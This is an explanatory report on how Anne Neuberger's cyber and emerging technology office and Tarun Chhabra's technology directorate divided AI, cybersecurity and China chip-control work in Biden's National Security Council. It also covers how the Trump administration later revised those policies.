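# Anne Neuberger's cyber and emerging technology office and the technology directorate in Biden's National Security Council

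## What were the two offices, and why did the NSC have both?

The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that advises the president on national security and coordinates the agencies. Under President Joe Biden, from January 2021 to January 2025, two parts of its staff had technology in their titles. Anne Neuberger, who came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was Deputy National Security Adviser for Cyber and Emerging Technology. Tarun Chhabra, a lawyer by training who had been studying technology competition with China at a Georgetown University think tank, led the directorate for technology and national security. A directorate is a team on the NSC staff responsible for one region or subject. The two portfolios overlapped, and no public document sets out how the NSC divided the work, so the evidence for who handled what comes from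 titles, official biographies, press calls and news reports.

### What NSC staff do

Congress created the NSC in 1947. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), the name now refers to three things: the council of cabinet members, the staff that serves it, and the process by which the White House settles questions that cut across agencies. Neuberger and Chhabra belonged to the staff. NSC aides cannot issue an export licence or patch the Treasury's network, because the agencies do that. *Biden's National Security Council to focus on global health, climate, cyber* (2021), a Washington Post report in the Anchorage Daily News, described the aides' usual job as refining the options, bringing them to the president for a decision and making sure the decision takes effect.

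Most of this work happens in committees. Biden set the rules for them in a memorandum of 4 February 2021, which brought back the name "interagency policy committee" for the lowest level (Secrecy News, 2021). Each of these committees brings together officials of about assistant-secretary rank to manage one topic from day to day and write the analysis their seniors use to make decisions. Above them sits the deputies committee, for the second-in-command of each department, and above that the principals committee, for the department heads. Biden's National Security Adviser, Jake Sullivan, chaired the principals committee. *White House Memo Outlines Structure of National Security Council* (Edwards, 2021) notes that the *principal* deputy national security adviser chaired the deputies committee. That was Jon Finer, so the word "deputy" in Neuberger's title did not by itself put her in charge of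 it. Sullivan chose the chairs of the interagency policy committees. No public list shows which of these committees Neuberger's office ran and which the technology directorate ran, though one would answer most questions about how the two offices divided their work.

Congress has little power to fill the gap. The Senate does not confirm the National Security Adviser or most other White House national security staff, and NSC staff rarely testify on matters of substance. Congress has capped the NSC's policy staff at 200, and many of them are on loan from other agencies. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that Garrett Berntsen, for instance, was deputy chief data officer at the State Department before becoming a director for technology and national security on the NSC staff.

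### Two appointments in one week

Chhabra's appointment came first. The Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021), published on 8 January, included him among some twenty senior NSC staff. Five days later, the transition announced Neuberger's appointment in a second release with the same title, which described her post as new. The Washington Post's report on the 8 January appointments had listed both a new senior position on cyber and emerging technology and, separately, Chhabra as senior director for technology, so the transition had already planned both posts by the time of the first release.

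The incoming administration created Neuberger's "cybersecurity-focused" role after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, according to The Hill's *Biden formally appoints NSA's Anne Neuberger to key national security position*. In December 2020 investigators had found that hackers, whom US officials believed to be Russian, had broken into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Washington Times (2021) gave the government's estimate of 18,000 affected clients, including the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and parts of the Pentagon. By 10 February 2021 Neuberger was leading the response. Bloomberg Law's *National Security Council's Neuberger Leads Hacking Response* (2021) reported that, according to NSC spokesperson Emily Horne, this meant guiding the agencies through the clean-up and identifying what had gone wrong in the government's handling of the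 incident.

The SolarWinds hack explains why the post was urgent better than it explains why the post was created. Donald Trump's White House had abolished the position of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anne Neuberger, Biden's Jewish pick for cybersecurity adviser*, citing Politico, presented the new job as a way to restore that leadership. In the same reorganisation, Biden was also adding senior NSC positions on global health and on democracy and human rights, which had nothing to do with the hack.

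The closest thing to an official reason came six months later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (Sullivan, 2021). Sullivan told an audience of AI and technology specialists that the administration had, for the first time, a deputy adviser "solely dedicated" to cybersecurity and emerging technology, because the subject needed a voice in every national security decision. He divided technology strategy into four efforts: investing in American strengths, promoting democratic values, protecting the "technology ecosystem" and working with allies. He mentioned Neuberger's post under protection, in a passage about ransomware, industrial control systems and the security of federal networks. He did not mention her office when he discussed semiconductor manufacturing, technical standards, export controls and talks with allies elsewhere in the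 speech.

Those were closer to Chhabra's subjects. His former employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), announced that he would assess America's competitive position in emerging technology, as part of a plan to join national security policy to economic policy. Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* published Horne's list of directorates that would work on China, which included Chhabra's team and those for global health, defence, democracy and international economics. Neuberger's office was not on it, though Horne said that China work extended to virtually every directorate and did not offer the list as complete.

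The two officials' careers fit this difference. Neuberger had held management jobs in government and business. At the NSA she was the first chief risk officer, a job created in 2013 after leaks about the agency's surveillance. She later led its election security work, served as a senior manager of its intelligence operations and set up its Cybersecurity Directorate, which had 4,000 people. Before government she had directed technology and operations at a stock-transfer company. Chhabra had mostly written and advised. He was a speechwriter for the Secretary of Defense from 2013 to 2015, then worked on strategic planning and human rights for Barack Obama's NSC until 2017, according to the dates in the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. At the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he helped lead a project on China's global influence, and in 2020, at CSET, he co-wrote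 a report on how the United States could shape AI through alliances with other democracies.

The National Cyber Director held a third White House cyber post, which is easy to confuse with Neuberger's. The director headed a separate office in the Executive Office of the President, with its own staff for technology security. Chris Inglis became the first director in July 2021.

### Rank and reporting lines

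The grades of White House staff, from highest to lowest, are assistant to the president, deputy assistant and special assistant. Neuberger was a deputy assistant, one grade above Chhabra, who was a special assistant. He still held that rank on 15 May 2024, when the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) named him as a leader of the American delegation to talks with China in Geneva.

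For more than a year at the start of the administration, another official, Jason Matheny, held the same rank as Neuberger and covered the same subject as Chhabra. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported CSET's announcement on 8 March 2021 that Matheny, its founding director and a former head of the intelligence community's research agency, was joining the White House. He was simultaneously deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, NSC coordinator for the same subject, and a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. According to the dates in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he stayed until June 2022. He then left to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which introduced him as having "led White House policy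 on technology and national security" (RAND, 2022).

That description and the higher grade suggest, but do not prove, that the coordinator ranked above the directorate. A coordinator could also work beside a directorate and connect it to other parts of the White House, which Matheny's job in the science office would have let him do. Chhabra did not take over Matheny's title immediately. He was still senior director in September 2022, when he spoke at Brookings about semiconductors and technical standards, according to Nextgov's *Technical Standards Work is a Priority for White House International Policy* (2022). The first sign of a promotion is the Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Tarun Chhabra*, a notice for a Harvard student seminar on 23 September 2024, which lists him as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. His title therefore changed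 between mid-May and late September 2024. For the last months of the administration, Chhabra and Neuberger held the same White House grade, although only she was a deputy national security adviser.

The public record does not show whether Chhabra reported to Neuberger or to Sullivan. The January 2021 release put him "under the direction of" Sullivan, but the phrase covered everyone in the release, including the senior directors for Europe and for speechwriting, so it does not identify his immediate superior. Horne's list for Axios presented technology and national security as a separate directorate with no deputy adviser over it, but it gave no superior for any of the other teams either. Ben Buchanan, an academic whom Matheny brought in to work on AI policy, told the Washington Examiner that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", which is consistent with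 either arrangement. The separate announcements, and Matheny's presence from March 2021, make it somewhat more likely that the directorate sat outside Neuberger's office, though nobody involved seems to have said so in public.

### What "emerging technology" meant in Neuberger's title

In Neuberger's case, "emerging technology" seems to have meant something narrower than it does to a reader in 2026, who is likely to think first of AI. The transition's biography of her gave one example of the emerging technology in her NSA work, quantum-resistant cryptography, which is encryption that a future quantum computer could not break. Later accounts of her White House job are similar. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Anne Neuberger* credits her with "primary responsibility" for national policy on cyber and emerging technologies, and lists the latter as quantum, spectrum (the allocation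 of radio frequencies) and advanced telecommunications (5G and 6G networks).

Stanford's Hoover Institution, which made her a visiting fellow for 2025–2026, gives much the same list and adds three documents, calling her a principal architect of each. An executive order of May 2021 set minimum security standards for federal networks and the software they use. A memorandum told agencies to find the systems that quantum computers could compromise and move them to stronger encryption. A cybersecurity order of January 2025 promoted defences that use AI. AI appears nowhere else in Hoover's account of her White House years, and it appears there as a tool for protecting networks. Most of this portfolio is close to her old agency's work on codes and communications.

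The Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* says he coordinated strategy on AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum science from 2021 to 2025, and led policy development on export controls, investment controls, data security and restrictions on foreign communications technology. Both his and Neuberger's portfolios included quantum. She may have focused on the danger to encryption and he on the race with China, but none of the biographies makes that distinction.

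These profiles deserve some caution. They date from after Neuberger had left government for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Chhabra for the AI company Anthropic, and such profiles are written to present their subjects well. They are better evidence of what each official wants to be known for than of who chaired a given meeting. None of the three mentions Biden's AI executive order of October 2023 or his AI memorandum of October 2024. The absence of AI from Neuberger's list is a reason to doubt that it was central to her job, but it doesn't prove that it wasn't.

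### The argument over where technology belonged

Biden's staff made these appointments while people in Washington were debating whether the NSC should have technology offices. Brendan McCord, a founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Zoe Weinberg, who had worked for the National Security Commission on AI, interviewed more than 25 officials and scholars and set out the options in Brookings' *How the NSC can better tackle emerging technology threats*. They found that earlier administrations had divided emerging technology among the cyber directorate and others, often defence or strategic planning, and had ended up without a coherent strategy. A Stanford version of the study, *Emerging Technology & The Future of The National Security Council*, described the NSC as "still playing catch-up".

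Their first option was to expand the NSC by adding a directorate for emerging technology and a new deputy national security adviser to oversee both it and the existing cyber directorate. Overseeing both would give the deputy influence inside the White House and show the agencies and industry that the subject mattered. Some of the staff would also hold posts at the National Economic Council or the science office, so that security concerns did not displace economic and scientific ones.

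One objection to another deputy was that it would mean more meetings and more claims on the National Security Adviser's attention. "Emerging technology" is also an awkward category for a team, because a problem such as a disinformation campaign grows out of the politics of a region that another directorate already covers. A more basic objection was that most of the expertise is in the departments. McCord and Weinberg's second option would leave it there, with an agency leading on each issue and the NSC keeping at most a coordinator with little staff. That would be slower to set up, but they thought it more likely to outlast one administration. It would also please those who believe that the NSC has grown too big. The Congressional Research Service put the staff at 300 to 400 people, compared with about 50 in the early 1990s, and reported complaints that junior aides were micromanaging the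 departments.

The best reply came from Christopher Kirchhoff, a former NSC director of strategic planning, whom McCord and Weinberg quote. He argued that no single department can lead on a technology with military, diplomatic, commercial, legal and ethical consequences, and that only the NSC is in a position to weigh them against each other. This seems right for something like advanced chips, where a security gain for the Pentagon can mean a lost sale for an American company. His argument supports having a strong convener in the White House, but it doesn't show that the convener needs two offices.

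Biden's arrangement looks much like the first option. It had the new deputy, the technology directorate and an official, Matheny, with a second post in the science office. McCord and Weinberg thank Chhabra for sharing his views, though they do not record what he advised. The design depended on a single deputy being in charge of both cyber and technology, but nothing in the public record shows that one was. If no deputy did have that role, the first officials up the chain with authority over both offices were Finer and Sullivan, who also oversaw the rest of the NSC's work.

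In April 2021, three months after Neuberger's appointment, the Center for a New American Security's *Trust the Process* still urged Biden to appoint a deputy national security adviser for technology competition. This official would answer to the National Security Adviser, the head of the National Economic Council and the head of the science office, and would have a coordination office for technology competition. Drafting may have begun before January, but the proposed job, which combined industrial policy, research and trade with security, was much closer to the work Matheny and Chhabra were doing at a lower level of the NSC than to leading the response to a hack.

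## Who handled AI?

AI became a major subject for the White House only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models widely known. Most of the public record of NSC staff's work on AI concerns three documents and one diplomatic meeting. The two offices' portfolios suggest that Chhabra's directorate treated AI as a strategic technology that the United States had to lead in and keep from its rivals, while Neuberger's office treated it as a tool and a threat in cybersecurity. These four cases mostly fit that division, but only two have strong evidence linking a named official to a policy.

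### The AI executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with domestic matters such as consumer protection, civil rights and hiring. Its main national security provision was a reporting duty, which Biden imposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful models had to tell the government about the training and about who held the models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what they had found in "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

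Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would take a little under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

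Some other provisions were closer to Neuberger's usual work. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government systems, and the Treasury had to report on how banks could manage cybersecurity risks from AI.

The evidence for her part in the order is a sentence in Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024), a report from CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. It described her as having "played a key role in the White House response to AI" and as having been "involved in crafting" the order. This is reasonable evidence that she took part. It is poor evidence that she led, because "involved in crafting" could cover anything from writing a section to commenting on a draft, and the phrase does not show which provisions she worked on. (Ben Horowitz, a founder of the venture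 capital firm she later joined, has since given his own account of her role.)

The order gave the coordinating jobs to more senior officials. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired a new White House AI Council that oversaw the agencies' work. The order also assigned Reed and Sullivan to run the process for a second document, on AI and national security. It did not assign any task by title to Neuberger or Chhabra.

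### The AI memorandum of October 2024

The second document was the AI memorandum, National Security Memorandum 25. Sullivan and Reed had 270 days, until late July 2024, to submit a draft, and Biden issued the final version on 24 October. The day before, two officials explained it to reporters on a background call, whose transcript the White House later published. They said staff had been in a policy process "over the last year or so". A separate group of lawyers had been working in parallel to check the plans against existing law and deal with new legal questions.

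Biden's memorandum covered both the companies that build AI and the agencies that use it. It served as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that became the government's main point of contact for AI developers. The institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The NSA would run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. National security agencies also had to acquire and use the most powerful AI systems, which often meant changing how they bought software. A classified annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries.

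A companion document, the Framework for AI Governance and Risk Management for National Security, barred agencies from using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer. They also could not remove humans from the actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also identified "high-impact" uses, which were permitted but called for more care.

The officials argued that these limits would speed adoption. One of them said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the law and policy allow. A reporter from Defense One, a military news site, asked why agencies should adopt commercial tools that make up answers and produce many false positives. The officials replied that agencies would have to accredit each system for its purpose, that much of the early work would be pilots, and that the White House expected to keep updating the framework.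 This was a fair answer about procedure, but the officials did not say how many errors an agency should tolerate.

The transcript does little to show who did the work, because the White House removed the speakers' names and offices. One official answered the questions on export controls and the sale of Americans' data, and left the prohibited uses to a colleague. The Aspen Security Forum's account of Chhabra's portfolio includes export controls and data security, but several people in the White House could have answered those questions. The directorate is the most likely office to have led work on a document about keeping America's lead over China in AI, but the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show how much Neuberger's staff contributed to the parts on cyber testing.

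Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, has said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. If so, he may have worked outside both offices. He may have drafted much of the memorandum while the directorate ran the meetings, or the directorate may have done both. Neither the transcript nor his description of his reporting line shows which. Buchanan and Reed both worked on AI, so the White House had at least one centre for it outside the two NSC offices.

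### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Chhabra and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation at the US-China talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should address the risks of advanced AI. The White House announced that Chhabra and Center would lead the delegation the day before the talks, in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). After the meeting it confirmed that they had done so and said that officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department had taken part.

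China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The governments issued separate summaries. According to *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, the United States raised concerns about China's "misuse of AI", and China objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on the technology. Both called the discussion constructive.

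This is the best evidence that Chhabra's directorate handled AI as a matter of foreign relations. But the choice of Chhabra may have had as much to do with China as with AI, since his team already worked on technology competition with China. The statements also name only the two leaders, so someone from Neuberger's office could also have been among the White House officials in the room.

### The cybersecurity order of January 2025

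Neuberger's clearest case is Executive Order 14144, on strengthening cybersecurity, which Biden signed on 16 January 2025, four days before the administration ended. Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security* reported the next day that she had "spearheaded" it, matching her Hoover profile. Axios interviewed Neuberger for the article, so the claim is close to first-hand, though she had an obvious interest in it.

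Most of the order concerned secure software, federal networks and encryption. One section dealt with AI, and it assigned several jobs:

- The Energy Department was to run a pilot on using AI to defend energy infrastructure, for instance by detecting flaws, installing fixes automatically and spotting malicious activity.
- The Defense Department was to set up a programme that used advanced AI models for cyber defence.
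- Research agencies were to fund large sets of labelled data for cyber defence research, and to open existing ones to academics.
- The same agencies were to give priority to research on the security of AI systems themselves and of the code that AI assistants write.
- The Pentagon, the Homeland Security Department and the intelligence agencies were to treat flaws in AI software as they treated other software flaws, by tracking them, reporting them and sharing warning signs of an attack.

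AI is a defensive tool in the first three items and a source of weaknesses in the last two. None of the five is about who leads the world in building it. This case fits the simple division best of the four.

### Does the division hold?

Neuberger's own summary of her work seems at first to contradict the claim that the technology directorate was responsible for AI. In her exit interview with Axios, she named AI as one of her office's three main subjects ("tentpoles", in the article's word) over four years. The others were China and software liability, the idea that companies should be legally responsible for security flaws in their products.

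She discussed these subjects mainly in terms of cybersecurity, however. On China, she talked about intruders who had spent years inside American power utilities and water systems, and about the minimum security requirements then set for companies. The directorate's work on China was largely about chips and technology controls. On AI, her examples were its use for cyber defence in the 2023 executive order and in the new cybersecurity order. To show what her office had achieved, she cited the share of pipelines (100%), railways (70%) and airports (60%) that met new cybersecurity requirements, but she gave no comparable figure for AI.

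The interview shows that AI was important to her office, and it supports the view that the office approached AI through cybersecurity. But it is limited evidence for all four years, because the office was occupied in 2021 with the SolarWinds clean-up and then with ransomware, and an official leaving in January 2025, when AI was widely covered in the news, had reason to emphasize it.

On balance, the division describes what each office emphasised, not a boundary that either had to respect. The "key role in the White House response to AI" that Bloomberg Law described is broader than cyber defence, and in the week she left, Neuberger published an article in Foreign Affairs on AI and espionage, which concerns intelligence as much as network security. Conversely, the AI memorandum extended into cyber by giving the NSA work on AI-assisted cyberattacks. The division also leaves out Reed and Buchanan.

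### What Trump did with the policies

Trump revoked the AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement. The Geneva talks had produced no agreement.

The cybersecurity order did better, because Trump amended it through Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025 rather than revoking it. Neuberger had told Axios that she hoped much of her team's work would last, because cybersecurity had stayed mostly nonpartisan, and part of the order did last. Trump removed the Energy Department pilot, the Pentagon's AI programme and the list of research priorities. He kept the instructions to open existing cyber defence data to academics and to manage flaws in AI software, both by 1 November 2025. Outside the AI section, he dropped Biden's plan to make software suppliers submit proof of secure development to the government, which was among the order's more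 demanding ideas.

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's AI memorandum "and associated guidance", apparently including the framework of prohibited uses. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump replaced Biden's memorandum because it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and had encouraged agencies to depend on single suppliers. Biden's officials had presented their rules as a way to speed adoption. Both administrations wanted national security agencies to get the most advanced models quickly, and they disagreed mainly about whether Biden's rules helped.

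Trump's version adds strong controls over suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. The ban on unlawful surveillance and the duty to respect civil liberties remain as general principles. The specific rule about nuclear weapons does not appear in the public text, though a classified annex was due within 90 days. Trump did not address his memorandum to the Commerce Department, home of the institute that Biden's memorandum had chartered.

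The NSC also has a smaller role in the new memorandum. The president's science adviser has a role in seven of its tasks, including waivers, computing resources and the review of security standards. The National Security Adviser has a role in three, all shared with the science adviser.

A week later, on 12 June 2026, Trump signed another directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It concerns the cybersecurity of national security systems, the networks that carry military, intelligence and classified work, rather than AI policy. It rescinds a different Biden memorandum, National Security Memorandum 8 of January 2022. Its only direct link to NSPM-11 is a requirement to coordinate a report on classified cloud services with the earlier directive's plan for computing resources. It also puts part of the January 2025 cybersecurity order, as amended, into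 effect for these systems, so in mid-2026 Trump's staff were still building on an order that Neuberger had led.

### Who has the AI portfolio now

Under Trump, the lead on AI has been a "czar", an informal name for a White House official who coordinates one subject. David Sacks, an investor, held the title of AI and crypto czar in December 2025, according to a photograph caption in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. By late September 2026, Trump was looking for someone to fill the post, and he told Axios that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would be good at it (Curi 2026, *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

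On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", a name that reflects the president's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, listed three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026), however, described Clayton and Ferguson as leading the group together in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

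Clayton's brief is wider than national security. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) described him as taking over broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The task force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and none of its four named members is on the NSC staff.

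## Who handled Chinese technology and data security?

Biden's staff worried about two kinds of technological threat from China. China could acquire advanced American technology, especially the chips used to train AI, and use it to strengthen its armed forces. It could also hack American networks, sell Americans equipment that it might control remotely, or buy data about them. Chhabra's directorate drove the White House's work on chips, and the evidence for this is better than for most claims about the two offices. Neuberger spoke for the White House on hacking. It is harder to tell who was responsible for data and Chinese-made equipment.

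### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. The rules had three main parts:

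- **Chips.** Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that passed two tests. One was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The other was a score of at least 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992.
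- **Supercomputers.** Exporters needed a licence for chips and parts going into Chinese machines that could perform 10¹⁷ high-precision operations per second.
- **Chipmaking.** Suppliers needed a licence to send tools to Chinese factories making advanced processors or memory chips, and Americans needed one to help those factories.

The rules also covered many chips made abroad, since the Taiwanese factories that produce Nvidia's designs rely on American tools and software. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the bureau closed this loophole by dropping the data-exchange test and judging chips by their total performance and their performance relative to size.

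The legal case for the controls was military. In December 2024 Gregory Allen of CSIS interviewed Buchanan for the centre's *International AI Policy* (2024) and pointed to procurement records showing that China had used American chips in its nuclear weapons programme. Buchanan replied that those facts were indisputable and "kind of all you need".

Chhabra's directorate also had a broader reason. According to a study of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the team believed that AI systems improved steeply with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. Earlier policy had aimed to keep China about two generations behind in chips. The new policy aimed for as large a lead as possible, because a buyer willing to pay for the extra hardware and electricity could match the newest chips by using many older ones.

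Treasury officials disagreed, arguing that China would catch up anyway and would be easier to bargain with if it depended on American chips than if it were forced to make its own. NSC officials answered that Xi was already trying to replace American technology, so further sales would help the Chinese military without creating lasting dependence. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra framed the question as how long the United States and its allies could keep their advantage, which depended on controlling the technology until China could make it.

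The NSC's answer weakens the Treasury's case but does not refute it. Xi wanted self-sufficiency before the October 2022 controls, but the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best American products. Whether the policy was wise depends largely on how long China will need to build the equipment it cannot buy.

### Who shaped the controls

Carnegie's study found that by the summer of 2021 the directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the principals committee approved. Officials had a first plan by late 2021. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments sided with the NSC, while the Treasury, the trade representative and the Commerce Department wanted narrower limits. This disagreement and lobbying by chip companies delayed a decision for most of 2022. One official told Carnegie that China's angry reaction to House Speaker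 Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August "enabled us to pull the trigger". Commerce ended up issuing the rules, although its secretary, Gina Raimondo, had been cautious about them.

The study describes Chhabra as a key player. It also names Chris McGuire, a member of his team who had come from the State Department. With Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff, McGuire worked out which points in the chip supply chain the United States could block and which legal powers it could use.

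Buchanan gave a similar account in his CSIS interview and named himself, Chhabra and McGuire among those who conceived the policy. He took no particular credit for the restrictions on chipmaking tools. Before becoming the White House's special adviser on AI, he had been a director for technology and national security on the NSC staff. That title suggests he worked on the controls from inside Chhabra's directorate, though he may have held a different position by the time of the AI memorandum.

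The case for Matheny is weaker. Carnegie credits him with overseeing technology policy as a whole, and he was in the White House when the principals approved the strategy. But he left four months before the controls came out, and Buchanan did not mention him. He probably had more influence on the strategy than on the final rules.

Most of this testimony comes from people who favoured the controls. Carnegie thanks Chhabra and McGuire for their help, and warns that some of the 33 former officials interviewed may have exaggerated their own roles. But a senior Treasury official on the losing side described the same disagreement, so it is hard to doubt that the NSC was pushing for tighter limits. Neuberger does not appear in Carnegie's account of the decision.

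### The dispute over staffing

Chhabra, Matheny and Buchanan all came from CSET, a Georgetown think tank whose researchers had worked on proposals for chip controls before Biden took office. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used government documents to argue that this connection was a problem. Matheny had hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Almost all of CSET's funding at the time came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported chip controls.

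Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had made a broader accusation in July 2024. He wrote in a letter to Raimondo that large technology companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing a New York Post article, he said that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the NSC, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He complained that agencies did not have to report such appointments to the government's personnel office. But Cruz was asking who had carried out the 2023 AI executive order, and did not mention the chip controls.

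Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He said that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

The Examiner's documents weaken the complaint about salaries in Buchanan's case. Georgetown paid him, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. He had also argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020, before Anthropic existed, that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI, so he is unlikely to have taken the idea from Anthropic or its investors. The Examiner also raises a subtler objection, that donors gain influence by supporting people who already agree with them. Buchanan's record does not rule that out, and Chhabra's later move to Anthropic gives critics more reason to press the objection.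 But nobody has produced evidence that a donor influenced any provision of the controls.

### The 2025 worldwide rule and chip controls today

The Trump administration rescinded the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, in January 2025. This framework was separate from the 2022 export controls on chips. The Examiner wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", which could lead readers to think that the 2022 controls had gone.

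The diffusion rule applied worldwide. Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule was meant to stop China from getting around the 2022 controls through third countries. A former official described the idea to Carnegie as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025) reports that Buchanan defended the policy in April 2025, arguing that a country with so large an advantage in computing power should be careful where it sends that power. Technology companies lobbied against the rule, and the Trump administration revoked it that May, shortly before companies had to comply. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in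 Geopolitical Crosshairs* reported that officials promised "much simpler" guidance in its place.

The 2022 controls survived, but Trump has since loosened them in one respect. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under Trump's plan, the United States would receive a 25% payment, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

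Since then the department has tightened the controls on sales elsewhere. In May 2026 it confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries also need licences, a requirement dating from 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In November it issued a rule on data centres abroad, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing a chip. The rule newly requires licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) noted that it gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Trump's officials have returned to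 the problem that the diffusion rule addressed, but their rule covers fewer countries and leaves more to the secretary's judgement.

### Hackers in utilities and telephone networks

Neuberger's public work on China mostly concerned two hacking campaigns. Microsoft exposed the group behind the first, which it calls Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies reported that these Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers used software already on the systems, which made them hard to detect. Since many of the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services during a crisis or war.

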